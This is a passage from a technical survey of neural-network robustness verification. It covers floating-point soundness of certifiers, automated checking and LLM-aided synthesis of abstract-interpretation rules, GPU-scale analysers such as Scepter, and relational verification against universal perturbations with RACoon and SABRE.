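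Each of their counterexamples to the complete verifier lies near a synthetic input, not inside the certified ball of an ordinary test image. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) did find misclassified inputs inside the certified radius of unaltered test images. It also cites evidence that verifiers designed for floating-point networks can give wrong results for quantized ones, which store their weights with fewer bits.

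A complete verifier certifies right up to the decision boundary, so it leaves no room for rounding errors. An incomplete verifier usually underestimates the margin, which might make it safe in practice. Murray tested this on a verifier that computes a constant L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L·d. It certifies an image if the image's margin exceeds L·ε, and it works with L2 balls rather than L-infinity balls. The verifier calculates with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness, so a false certificate can come only from rounding in the network.

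Murray found 30 false certificates for each of three float32 networks, but at radii between about 4·10^-8 and 2·10^-6. With the 16-bit format, the radii rose to between 4·10^-4 and 9·10^-3. A separate search at the usual radii, restricted to test images and other images with 8-bit pixels, found no false certificates on the ordinarily trained networks.

The result changed when Murray modified the weights by adding a large constant to the last hidden layer and subtracting it in the output layer, as in the running network above. This barely affects the real-number network, and the verifier's constant L doesn't depend on such additions.

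| Dataset | Constant added | Radius (L2) | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 million | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 million | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

The MNIST network's accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33% after the change, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem. The search can miss counterexamples, so these counts are lower bounds. Rounding is probably a minor risk at the usual radii if the network comes from a trusted source. A buyer who accepts someone else's weights with a certificate that assumes real-number arithmetic has much less protection.

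### DeepPoly's interval coefficients

Singh and colleagues acknowledge in the DeepPoly paper that their rules are unsound in floating point unless the analyser allows for rounding. They therefore replace each coefficient and constant in DeepPoly's expressions with an interval, rounding its lower end down and its upper end up. For example, if a ReLU has input bounds l = -1 and u = 2, its upper line has slope 2/3, which binary floating point cannot represent exactly, so DeepPoly stores a lower and an upper limit for the slope. The lower line's slope is 0 or 1, so it needs no interval.

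Backsubstitution then has to handle coefficients whose sign may be uncertain. When DeepPoly computes a lower bound and reaches a term with coefficient interval [w-, w+], it proceeds as follows:

- If w- ≥ 0, it substitutes the neuron's lower expression.
- If w+ ≤ 0, it substitutes the neuron's upper expression.
- If the interval contains both negative and positive numbers, it replaces the whole term with the smallest value that the term can take, given the neuron's numerical bounds.

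The last case reduces precision because it discards the neuron's relation to earlier ones. It arises when terms nearly cancel, as the two x2 terms did in the upper bound on x7. If rounding leaves a coefficient between -10^-7 and 10^-7 for a variable in [-1, 1], the bound loosens by at most 10^-7, but the loss grows with the neuron's range and the number of such terms. Storing intervals also doubles the memory that the coefficients need.

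When the input range of a sigmoid or tanh is narrow, rounding can tilt the upper line enough to cross the curve it should stay above. DeepPoly detects this and uses the constant bounds g(l) and g(u) instead. Singh and colleagues say that this happens frequently for small perturbations.

Outward rounding accounts for errors in the analyser's own arithmetic, but the network's rounding needs an additional allowance. In the modified running network, x10 appears in both x11 and x12, so backsubstitution cancels it. The float32 program rounds x10 away in x11 but keeps it in x12, so the x10 terms no longer cancel. An analyser that rounds its coefficients carefully will still miss this unless it also adds an error term for each sum that the network rounds. Singh and colleagues define the floating-point version of γ as a set of floating-point vectors, and their constraint for a single affine step allows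 for a rounded sum. The paper doesn't explicitly give an allowance for the step where backsubstitution collects terms.

GPUPoly, the version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, has a more explicit guarantee. According to Serre and colleagues, its certificates cover rounding both in GPUPoly's own computation and when the network runs. Covering this rounding can make the analysis much less precise. In Murray's tests on five float32 image classifiers, GPUPoly certified almost nothing on four. Even after Murray reduced its rounding allowance below what soundness requires, it lost most of its real-number certificates on three.

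Murray's own method keeps the constant L for the real-number network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs at any point in the ball. To be certified, an image needs a margin large enough to cover both the change allowed by L and the rounding error. The method certified more images than GPUPoly on four of the five networks and nearly as many on the fifth, and it was more than ten times faster. The comparison somewhat favours Murray's method, because the networks were trained to suit this type of certificate. A proof assistant, which checks every step of a mathematical proof, has verified the theory for activation functions that introduce no rounding, such as ReLU. The Python program that issues the certificates has not been verified.

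### Checking an analyser's rules automatically

Rounding aside, a certificate also depends on the analyser's rules being correct. Authors of new analysers usually prove this by hand, as Singh and colleagues did for DeepPoly. ConstraintFlow, a programming language for writing analysers, makes it possible to automate these proofs. An analyser in ConstraintFlow has three parts:

1. the information stored for each neuron and the constraints it must satisfy
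2. a rule for each operation, such as an affine step or ReLU
3. the order in which the analyser works through the network.

A certifier written in this language gives the rules for one representative neuron and does not specify how a computer should process a whole layer. The language has built-in types for linear expressions over neurons and for expressions over noise variables, so it can describe both DeepPoly and DeepZ. The DeepPoly description takes about 20 lines. The version printed in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* always uses 0 as the lower line for an unstable ReLU, which is simpler than the original area rule.

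That paper introduces ProveSound, which turns each rule into a question for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. For the upper line of an unstable ReLU, the question amounts to whether any numbers satisfy

l < 0 < u, l ≤ x ≤ u, y = max(0, x) and y > u·(x - l)/(u - l).

If the solver finds no counterexamples, the line is a valid upper bound. Suppose someone had mistakenly written the line as u·x/(u - l) instead of u·(x - l)/(u - l). The solver could then return l = -1, u = 1 and x = 1, where the ReLU's output is 1 but the supposed upper bound is only 0.5.

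Affine steps are harder to check because a neuron can have any number of predecessors, and its bounds can refer to neurons anywhere earlier in the network. Encoding every possible connection among 10,000 neurons would require about 100 million edges, far too many for the solver. ProveSound instead uses a small network fragment called a symbolic DNN. The fragment's values, weights and bounds are variables, so it represents every part of a network to which the rule could apply.

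Backsubstitution also repeats an unknown number of times. The analyser's developer therefore states a condition that must hold throughout, such as that the current expression never exceeds the neuron it bounds from below. If the solver shows that a substitution preserves this condition, the condition holds after any number of substitutions.

The paper describes the method as bounded verification and reports results for networks with any number of layers, each with millions of learned parameters. The guarantee applies to the rules in ConstraintFlow, which use real numbers. If an analyser follows these rules exactly and returns a positive lower bound on a margin, the true margin is positive. The guarantee doesn't show that any particular network is robust, and it doesn't cover the code of established libraries such as auto_LiRPA and ERAN, which often differs greatly from the mathematics.

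### Generating new rules

An automatic checker also makes it possible to use rules from an unreliable source. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* has a language model write candidate rules in ConstraintFlow. A second model repairs syntax and type errors, and ProveSound tests the valid candidates. If a candidate fails, the system measures how badly it violates soundness and gives the language model that score and a counterexample. It repeats this until a candidate passes or the attempts run out.

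The main example is HardSigmoid, an activation function that is 0 below -3, 1 above 3, and x/6 + 1/2 in between. The paper says that nobody had published a sound DeepPoly rule for it that covers all input ranges. A natural first attempt would be to copy the upper line from the ReLU rule, which connects the graph's two end points. That works if the range ends before 3. On [-5, 5], however, the line is (x + 5)/10, which is only 0.8 at x = 3, where the function has already reached 1. A valid pair of lines for this range is

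(x + 3)/8 ≤ HardSigmoid(x) ≤ (x + 5)/8.

The system used Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available language model, to find a sound rule for HardSigmoid. The paper reports that the system's rules are about as good as handwritten ones for common functions, and that it also found precise rules for more complex functions. The paper also proves that the search ends in finitely many steps under certain conditions, although the practical version can still stop without finding a rule.

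The language model's mistakes can't make an accepted rule unsound, because ProveSound checks every candidate separately. An accepted rule may still be of little use. The score measures only unsoundness, so a rule that allowed every possible output would get a perfect score, and precision has to be tested separately.

### From rules for neurons to programs for layers

ConstraintFlow originally could not run an analyser on a real network. Fast programs process entire layers as tensors, which are arrays of numbers with one or more dimensions. It is easy to make mistakes when translating rules for single neurons into tensor operations. Suppose a program multiplies a 2 × 2 table of ones by the list (2, 3). If each number in the list multiplies a row, the result has rows (2, 2) and (3, 3). If each multiplies a column, both rows are (2, 3). Both versions run without an error message, but only one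 matches the original rule.

Neuton, from 2025, does this translation automatically. It tracks what each dimension represents and inserts the necessary repetitions and sums. Avaljot Singh is the first author of the Neuton paper, and Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois, first author of the DeepPoly paper, is a co-author. They and their colleagues prove that the translated program computes what the neuron-level rules specify. This closes much of the gap between ProveSound's guarantee and running code, though the proof still assumes exact real arithmetic.

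Neuton also saves memory. Most coefficients in an analyser's tensors are zero, and the others form blocks that correspond to the network's layers. Neuton stores these blocks in compact forms. A direct translation without this format and Neuton's other optimisations was 30 times slower on average, and it crashed or timed out in many cases.

The group tested Neuton with eight analysers on 32 networks and found its speed competitive with hand-optimised libraries. The group's later measurements suggest that this depends on the hardware. When running DeepPoly, Neuton was faster than the established tools IVAN and ERAN on CPUs, but about five times slower than auto_LiRPA on GPUs.

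### GPUPoly's shortcut

GPUPoly, which appeared several years before Neuton, scaled to large networks by avoiding backsubstitution where possible. It first runs interval analysis, which is much faster than backsubstitution. If the intervals already show that a ReLU is stable, as they do for the one after x7 in the original running example, the ReLU's rule is exact and tighter bounds would make no difference. GPUPoly therefore backsubstitutes only for the remaining ReLUs.

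Serre and colleagues report that GPUPoly is as precise as DeepPoly and much faster on most networks. It was no faster on networks trained on PGD attacks, presumably because intervals are too loose on these networks to show that many ReLUs are stable. The experiments in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) used 16 networks, the largest a ResNet34 with about a million neurons. The main competitor was CROWN-IBP, which also runs on GPUs but doesn't account for rounding.

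### How Scepter reuses the structure of the bounds

Analysing many images with the same network repeats a lot of work. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, introduce Scepter, which does the repeated part once for each architecture.

Their example has two convolutional layers with a ReLU layer between them, and each convolution reads three neighbouring values. Let h_j be the first convolution's outputs, with

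h_j = v0·x_j + v1·x_(j+1) + v2·x_(j+2),

and let λ_j be the slope of the lower line for each ReLU. If the second convolution's weights w0, w1 and w2 are non-negative, its first output y0 satisfies

y0 ≥ w0·λ0·h0 + w1·λ1·h1 + w2·λ2·h2.

Substituting for the h_j gives a bound that involves exactly x0 to x4. The coefficient of x2, for example, is w0·λ0·v2 + w1·λ1·v1 + w2·λ2·v0. The coefficients depend on the weights and the input region, but the five positions are always the same, because combining two convolutions of width 3 and stride 1 gives a window of width (3 - 1)·1 + 3 = 5.

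The architecture also determines how much the analyser must store. A convolution uses the same three weights at every position, so the analyser can store them once. Backsubstitution through the ReLU layer multiplies each weight by a different λ_j, so the rows no longer share values. An image layer of 32 × 32 positions then requires 1,024 times as many stored numbers.

Neuton works out these positions and storage forms again in every analysis. The main processor makes these decisions while the graphics processor waits for its next operation. Scepter separates the two kinds of work:

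1. It runs the analysis on tensors that have shapes but contain no numbers, and records the positions, storage forms and number of repetitions.
2. It uses this record to generate a program that contains only the numerical operations.
3. It runs the program for each new set of weights or input region.

One obstacle is that backsubstitution normally continues until no non-zero coefficients remain to be replaced, which depends on the numbers. Scepter instead follows the network's connections, so it sometimes substitutes for a neuron whose coefficient is zero, but this doesn't change the expression. The generated program still makes the decisions that need the numbers, such as choosing a lower or upper expression by the sign of a coefficient. To save memory, Scepter can also process a layer's neurons in groups and discard each group's intermediate results before starting the next.

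Singh and colleagues tested eight analysers on 44 networks. The table shows how many times faster Scepter ran DeepPoly on a graphics processor, averaged over the networks that both tools completed.

| Compared tool | Under 10,000 neurons | 10,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 to 1 million | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuton | 32.0 | 25.8 | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| auto_LiRPA | 8.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| GPUPoly | 6.0 | 6.6 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
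| IVAN | 22.3 | none completed | none completed | 22.3 |

Scepter's advantage over auto_LiRPA shrinks to a factor of two on the largest networks in the table. Compared with Neuton, Scepter reduces GPU idle time by a factor of 128 but data transfer time by a factor of only 2.3, which suggests that most of its gain over Neuton comes from removing the repeated decisions.

Scepter's specialised program provably gives the same bounds as the original analyser in exact arithmetic. The proof doesn't cover the compiled code, where reordering operations can change the rounding.

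### Finishing an analysis and proving robustness

With a limit of 1,000 seconds per run, Scepter completed the DeepPoly analysis of two networks that no other DeepPoly tool in the comparison could finish. The largest network that any of the others completed was a ResNet34.

| Network | Images | Neurons | ε | Completed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | CIFAR-10 | 967,680 | 0.001 | Scepter and at least one other tool |
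| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | 2,940,928 | 0.00004 | Scepter only |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet, a large collection of photographs | 13,555,712 | 0.000075 | Scepter only |

This counts only DeepPoly with full backsubstitution. The study lists the variant that skips stable ReLUs separately, as BoxPoly. GPUPoly also completed BoxPoly on ResNet50, but took 6.7 times as long as Scepter. Looser analysers had already reached this scale, since auto_LiRPA completed both interval analysis and CROWN-IBP on VGG-16 in at most 1.3 times Scepter's time.

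An analysis can finish and still return bounds too loose to prove anything. Singh and colleagues write that Scepter "certifies both" large networks, while α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on one and out of time on the other. But in their main evaluation they measure speed, memory and completion, and don't report how many images Scepter proved robust on either network. The evaluation is therefore evidence that DeepPoly can run on networks this large, but not that its bounds are still useful.

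The radii were also extremely small. The gap between neighbouring 8-bit brightness levels is nearly 100 times the radius for ResNet50 and about 50 times the radius for VGG-16, so even a successful proof would cover no other 8-bit image. Rounding is also a concern at this scale. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, the radius for ResNet50 is only about 670 times the largest relative error of a single float32 operation, and running the network involves many such operations in sequence.

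Scepter's speed did lead to more proofs on much smaller networks. The group used it for input splitting, which divides the input region into smaller regions and analyses each separately, much as branch and bound does with ReLUs. In a test on 80 stability properties of a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone, Scepter proved all 80 within 19 seconds each, processing about six million regions per second. The same procedure with auto_LiRPA proved 12 within the 25-second limit. Since auto_LiRPA was only about six times slower on the 12 properties that both proved, a two-minute limit might have removed most of the difference. In a second test, on 36 control problems with a 100-second limit, Scepter solved 33 and auto_LiRPA 32.

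## Properties that compare several executions

Local robustness concerns one execution, meaning one run of a network on one input, but other properties concern several executions together. For example, a faulty camera might add the same faint pattern to every photograph, and its owner might want to know how many of 20 photographs the network could misclassify because of it. Certifying each photograph separately often can't answer this, because the pattern could then differ between photographs.

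### Relational properties

Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, define a relational property of k executions by two conditions. The input condition Φ determines which combinations of inputs count, and the output condition Ψ states what their outputs must satisfy. A network N has the property if

Ψ(N(x1), ..., N(xk)) is true whenever Φ(x1, ..., xk) is true.

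A universal perturbation is a single perturbation δ added to many inputs. Given k images, the worst-case accuracy is the smallest share that the network classifies correctly when the same δ, with every coordinate between -ε and ε, is added to all of them. Banerjee and Singh argue that attackers can rarely tailor a perturbation to each input in practice, so real attacks increasingly use one that works on many. Backdoor attacks also use a universal perturbation. The attacker manipulates the training data so that a fixed pattern, the trigger, later makes the network output a label the attacker chose.

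Suppose a network reads a string of k binary digits, each from its own image. The Hamming distance between the true string and the predicted string is the number of positions where they differ. Under a universal perturbation, the worst-case Hamming distance is k minus the smallest number of images that the network classifies correctly. For a string of 20 digits, a worst-case accuracy of 85% means a worst-case distance of 3.

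Two networks, such as an original and its compressed copy, are equivalent on a region if their outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance for every input in that region.

### Exact answers for each input are not enough

Suppose a classifier takes a number x and answers A if x is positive and B if x is negative. Let the two inputs be 0.5, with correct label A, and -0.5, with correct label B, and let ε = 1. Adding -1 to the first input makes its answer wrong, and adding 1 to the second makes its answer wrong. Neither input is locally robust, so even a complete verifier that examines them separately can guarantee only a worst-case accuracy of 0.

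But no single shift causes both errors. If the margin is x when A is correct and -x when B is correct, a shared shift δ gives the margins

0.5 + δ and 0.5 - δ.

These always add up to 1, so at least one is positive. The worst-case accuracy is therefore 1/2. Banerjee and Singh point out that a verifier can be complete for single executions but incomplete for relational properties.

### A second loss inside the network

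A verifier can also lose precision by relaxing the executions separately. Feed the same x, between -1 and 1, to two copies of a ReLU with outputs y and y'. The outputs are always equal, so the true difference is 0. DeepPoly bounds each copy between 0 and 0.5·x + 0.5, which gives

y - y' ≤ 0.5·x + 0.5 ≤ 1.

If the lower line for y' has slope λ instead of 0, the bound becomes

y - y' ≤ (0.5 - λ)·x + 0.5 ≤ 0.5 + |0.5 - λ|.

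The best slope is 0.5, which reduces the bound to 0.5. No slope can reduce it further, because at x = 0 the relaxation allows one copy to output 0.5 while the other outputs 0.

However, the best slope for y' alone is 0, so an analyser that optimises each execution separately would choose it and allow a difference of 1.

### Sharing the perturbation at the input

One approach is to give an ordinary verifier a product network, which contains a copy of the original network for each execution. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) does this for fairness, a relational property because it compares the network's decisions about different people. According to Banerjee and Singh, CertiFair's verifier treats the copies as independent. Such an analysis would still guarantee only 0 on the two-input classifier.

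Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, connect the executions through the shared perturbation. For each image x_i and rival class j, they use backsubstitution to get a linear lower bound in terms of δ:

margin of x_i + δ over class j ≥ a_ij·δ + b_ij.

Here a_ij has one coefficient per pixel, and a_ij·δ is the sum of each coefficient times the change in its pixel. An ordinary verifier would minimise each bound separately, which allows δ to differ from image to image. Zeng and colleagues instead keep δ as a variable and search for the single perturbation that leaves the fewest images certified.

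This search is a mixed-integer program. For n images, an equivalent and slightly simpler version minimises

(q_1 + ... + q_n)/n

under these constraints:

- Every coordinate of δ is between -ε and ε.
- Each q_i and each s_ij is 0 or 1, and every image has exactly one s_ij equal to 1.
- For every image and rival, a_ij·δ + b_ij ≤ τ·(q_i + 1 - s_ij), where τ is a large constant.

The variables s_ij select one rival for each image. If q_i = 0, the third constraint forces the bound for the selected rival to be at most 0. The solver can therefore count an image as a possible error only if δ makes at least one of its bounds 0 or less.

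For the two-input classifier, the bounds are exactly 0.5 + δ and 0.5 - δ. At most one of them can be 0 or less, so the program returns the correct worst-case accuracy of 1/2.

With ten classes, the program has ten integer variables per image, regardless of network size. An exact encoding could need an integer variable for every ReLU in every execution.

Zeng and colleagues compared their program with separate certificates from the same kind of linear bounds. They used 100 random images per dataset and averaged over three runs. The table shows certified worst-case accuracy.

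| Dataset, network and training | ε | Separate perturbations | Shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Conv-small, ordinary | 8/255 | 52.3% | 63.3% |
| MNIST, Conv-4-layer, ordinary | 8/255 | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| MNIST, Conv-4-layer, PGD | 32/255 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| MNIST, Conv-big, ordinary | 8/255 | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-2B, PGD | 3/255 | 28.7% | 33.0% |

Sharing the perturbation raised certified accuracy by up to 13 points, but it made no difference on Conv-big, where the linear bounds were too loose to certify any image.

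Results from attacks suggest that the bounds can be very loose. In a comparison of defences at ε = 16/255, an undefended network had a certified accuracy of 0.33%, but the most effective of three universal attacks lowered its actual accuracy by only 0.41 percentage points. A stronger attack might have lowered it further, but seems unlikely to close most of the gap. A network trained with interval bounds reached a certified accuracy of 95.66% in the same comparison.

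Zeng and colleagues also used their certificates to look for backdoors. They trained networks on PGD attacks using backdoored data, then computed the certified accuracy for each class. The attacker's chosen class had a noticeably higher certified accuracy than the other classes. They suggest that PGD training makes the network rely more on the trigger, because the trigger is a more dependable signal than the images' natural features.

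### From a batch to all images

The program's guarantee covers only the images in the batch, but a universal perturbation is supposed to work on new images too. Zeng and colleagues therefore derive a statistical guarantee for the distribution the images come from.

Let δ* be the perturbation that gives the lowest accuracy over the whole distribution. It doesn't depend on which images are in the batch. If the n images are independent random draws, the share certified at δ* is an average of n independent yes-or-no results. With probability at least 1 - ξ, this average is at most t above its expected value, where t solves

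(1 + 4t)·ln(1 + 4t) - 4t = (4/n)·ln(1/ξ).

The expected certified share can't exceed the network's true accuracy at δ*. The program's result can't exceed the share certified at δ*, because the program minimises over all perturbations. The true accuracy under any allowed perturbation is therefore at least the program's result minus t, with probability at least 1 - ξ.

At 90% confidence, the correction t is about 27.5 percentage points for a batch of 20 images, 11.5 for 100 and 3.5 for 1,000. Using 1,000 images, Zeng and colleagues concluded that, with at least 90% probability, the ordinarily trained Conv-4-layer network keeps an accuracy above 84.73% under any universal perturbation of radius 6/255.

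### RACoon's linear program

Zeng and colleagues fix the linear bounds before they connect the executions. RACoon, Banerjee and Singh's verifier, also adjusts the bounds to suit the relational property.

Take n images and one rival class for each, and write the lower bound on the i-th margin as a_i·δ + b_i. To prove that no shared perturbation causes all n errors, RACoon starts from this linear program:

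minimise t, subject to a_i·δ + b_i ≤ t for every i, with every coordinate of δ between -ε and ε.

For a given δ, the smallest possible t is the largest of the n bounds. The minimum of the program is therefore

t* = min over δ of (max over i of a_i·δ + b_i).

If t* is positive, at least one margin is positive for every δ, so the network always classifies at least one of the images correctly. If t* is zero or negative, some δ makes all n bounds zero or negative, so these particular bounds can't prove the property. The program therefore adds no imprecision beyond that of the linear bounds.

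The dual program gives a formula that is easier to optimise. Choose non-negative weights θ_1 to θ_n that add up to 1, multiply the i-th constraint by θ_i, and add the results:

θ_1·(a_1·δ + b_1) + ... + θ_n·(a_n·δ + b_n) ≤ t.

The minimum of the left-hand side over δ is therefore a lower bound on t*. By linear programming duality, the best weights make this bound equal to t*.

The weighted sum is linear in δ, so its minimum is its value at δ = 0 minus ε times the sum of its absolute coefficients, as in Fast-Lin. If a_i[p] is the coefficient of pixel p in the i-th bound, this minimum is

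G = (sum over i of θ_i·b_i) - ε·(sum over p of |sum over i of θ_i·a_i[p]|).

With several images, coefficients of opposite sign can cancel inside the absolute value. This happens when a change to a pixel lowers one image's margin and raises another's.

In the two-input classifier, a_1 = 1, a_2 = -1, b_1 = b_2 = 0.5 and ε = 1, so

G = 0.5 - |θ_1 - θ_2|.

Putting all the weight on one input gives -0.5, the same result as a separate analysis. Equal weights give 0.5, which proves that no shift makes both answers wrong.

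### Choosing slopes for several executions

The coefficients a_i and constants b_i depend on the slopes of the lower lines in the i-th execution. α-CROWN would optimise these slopes for each margin separately. RACoon adjusts the slopes of all n executions and the weights θ together, using gradient ascent to raise G. As with α-CROWN, the result is sound even if the search doesn't find the best values. The best value of G is at least the best separate bound, because putting all the weight on one execution gives that execution's separate bound.

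A small example shows why joint optimisation helps. Let δ be a single number between -1 and 1, and suppose the two margins are

ReLU(0.4 + δ) - 0.2 and 0.3 - δ.

Both margins are positive at δ = 0. The first is negative or zero only for δ ≤ -0.2, and the second only for δ ≥ 0.3, so no δ makes both fail. A lower line of slope λ gives the first margin the lower bound λ·(0.4 + δ) - 0.2.

| Slope λ | Lower bound on the first margin alone | Minimum of the linear program for both margins |
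|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.2 | -0.2 |
| 1 | -0.8 | 0.25 |

An analyser that considers only the first execution chooses slope 0, and the relational proof fails. With slope 1, the bounds are 0.2 + δ and 0.3 - δ. Equal weights cancel δ and give G = 0.25, so the proof succeeds. DeepPoly's area rule would also choose slope 1 here, but only by coincidence.

Banerjee and Singh found the same effect on pairs of real images, using small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In all four cases they plotted, joint optimisation proved that no common perturbation caused both errors, while separate optimisation did not. Putting the separately optimised bounds into the linear program wasn't enough. For the MNIST network with DiffAI training, this raised the lower bound from -0.2 to -0.05, which is still negative.

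### From small groups to worst-case accuracy

Proofs about small groups can be combined into a bound on accuracy. If no perturbation causes errors on any two of three images, at most one can fail at a time, and the worst-case accuracy is at least 2/3. With 20 images, however, there are more than a million groups. RACoon therefore optimises only some of them:

1. Run an ordinary verifier on each image and set aside those it proves robust. This loses no precision, because the network classifies these images correctly under every allowed δ.
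2. Of the remaining images, select the six whose margins have the highest lower bounds and are therefore closest to a proof.
3. Optimise the slopes jointly for every group of one to four of these six images. There are 56 such groups, and each gets 20 optimisation steps.
4. Put all the resulting linear bounds, together with the original ones, into a mixed-integer program like that of Zeng and colleagues. Its minimum is the certified worst-case accuracy.

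Because the program keeps the original bounds, its result is provably at least as good as what Zeng and colleagues get from the same starting bounds.

Having several rival classes also multiplies the number of cases. With nine rivals for each image, a group of four images has 9^4 = 6,561 combinations. RACoon selects only the rival with the lowest initial bound for each image, optimises the slopes for that combination, and reuses them for the other rivals. The reused slopes may not be optimal for those rivals, but the resulting bounds are still sound.

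### What RACoon gained

Banerjee and Singh tested sets of 20 random images from MNIST or 10 from CIFAR-10, repeating each test ten times and averaging the results. The networks had between 60,000 and 2.5 million parameters. The table shows certified worst-case accuracy for eight of the 14 combinations of dataset and network. In the column before RACoon, the slopes come from α-CROWN, and a mixed-integer program then adds the shared perturbation. COLT is another method of certified training.

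| Dataset, network and training | ε | Separate analysis | Zeng and colleagues | Separately optimised slopes | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvSmall, ordinary | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 50.5% | 54.0% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall, COLT | 0.15 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| MNIST, IBPSmall, IBP | 0.13 | 74.5% | 75.0% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| MNIST, IBPMedium, IBP | 0.20 | 80.5% | 82.0% | 91.0% | 93.5% |
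| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall, ordinary | 1/255 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, IBPSmall, IBP | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, IBPMedium, IBP | 3/255 | 46.0% | 50.0% | 63.0% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig, DiffAI | 3/255 | 17.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

RACoon certified more than the method of Zeng and colleagues on every network, by up to 16.5 points on MNIST and 22 points on CIFAR-10. Optimising the executions together accounts for a little less than half of the average improvement of 10 points across all 14 networks. On IBPSmall, 12 of the 22 points come from separately optimised slopes and 10 from everything RACoon adds. On the CIFAR-10 ConvBig, separately optimised slopes account for the whole gain.

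RACoon's lead can also shrink with more images. Banerjee and Singh used the statistical guarantee of Zeng and colleagues to estimate accuracy over the whole distribution. On the ordinarily trained MNIST network, RACoon's estimate was 6 points higher than that of Zeng and colleagues with 20 images, but only 1 point higher with 50. RACoon jointly optimises at most six images, and the ordinary verifier left about 32 of the 50 unproved on this network, so most of those 32 kept their original bounds. On the COLT network, where about 17 of 50 were left unproved, the lead stayed close to 16 points.

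Selecting more images increases certified accuracy but takes longer. When only single images and pairs were optimised on the ordinarily trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1, selecting seven images instead of two raised certified accuracy from 26.5% to 34.5% and running time from 1.4 to 5.1 seconds. Adding groups of three or four improved accuracy by at most one percentage point, so most of the benefit came from pairs.

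The results for Hamming distance follow the same pattern. For strings of 20 digits and an IBP-trained network at ε = 0.3, separate analysis proved that the network misreads at most 12 digits on average. The method of Zeng and colleagues lowered this limit to 11, and RACoon lowered it to 3.

RACoon took longer than the method of Zeng and colleagues, but even on the ConvBig networks it needed less than 8 seconds for 20 MNIST images and less than 12 for 10 CIFAR-10 images. Banerjee and Singh say that RACoon doesn't scale to networks trained on larger datasets such as ImageNet, and they consider only ReLU networks. It is incomplete, and they leave combining it with branch and bound to future work. Their comparison includes no attacks, so it doesn't show how far the certified accuracies are from the true ones.

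### Bounding the difference directly

Banerjee and Singh say that RACoon uses dependencies between executions at all layers. It does this by choosing the slopes in all layers jointly, but has no constraints that connect a hidden neuron in one execution to the same neuron in another. With the two identical ReLUs, this can reduce the bound on the difference to 0.5 but not to 0.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies global robustness, a property for which such connections are especially useful. A network is globally robust on a region if any two inputs in the region that differ by at most ε in every coordinate give outputs that differ by at most a chosen tolerance. The paper's example is adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic conditions should not produce drastically different control actions. Both inputs can vary,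 whereas local robustness fixes a central input.

They build on an earlier verifier, RaVeN, which treats the difference between corresponding neurons as an additional variable. Write Δx for the difference between the inputs of a ReLU in the two executions and Δy for the difference between its outputs. An affine step multiplies the differences by its weights, and its constants cancel. For a ReLU with Δx between l < 0 and u > 0, the relaxation is

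l·(u - Δx)/(u - l) ≤ Δy ≤ u·(Δx - l)/(u - l).

These lines are valid because ReLU never decreases and never increases faster than its input, so Δy always lies between 0 and Δx. When both copies receive the same input, Δx is 0, so the lines give the exact answer, Δy = 0.

The neuron x7 in the running network shows how much this helps. Let the two inputs differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. DeepPoly's separate range for x7 is [0, 3], so it allows a difference of 3 between the executions. But Δx3 and Δx4 both lie between -0.2 and 0.2, and the relaxation above gives

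Δx7 ≤ 0.5·Δx3 + 0.1 + 0.5·Δx4 + 0.1 = Δx1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3.

The true maximum is 0.2. Even the exact range of x7 in each execution, [0, 2], would allow a difference of 2.

Fukuda and colleagues tighten such bounds with a branch-and-bound verifier called SABRE. Ordinary branch and bound splits on the sign of a ReLU's input, while SABRE splits on the sign of a difference. If Δx ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ Δy ≤ Δx, and if Δx ≤ 0, then Δx ≤ Δy ≤ 0. In the example, splitting on both Δx3 and Δx4 gives these cases:

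| Case | Upper expression for Δx7 | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Δx3 ≥ 0 and Δx4 ≥ 0 | Δx3 + Δx4 = 2·Δx1 | 0.2 |
| Δx3 ≥ 0 and Δx4 ≤ 0 | Δx3 | 0.2 |
| Δx3 ≤ 0 and Δx4 ≥ 0 | Δx4 | 0.2 |
| Δx3 ≤ 0 and Δx4 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest bound, 0.2, is now exact. This doesn't always happen, because the sign of Δx doesn't determine Δy. If Δx = 1, Δy can be anything from 0, when both inputs are negative, to 1, when both are positive. SABRE is therefore incomplete even if it splits on every difference.

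For each split, SABRE uses the dual of its linear program to estimate which difference would tighten the output bound most. If the program returns a pair of inputs that seems to violate the property, SABRE runs the network on both to see whether the violation is real.

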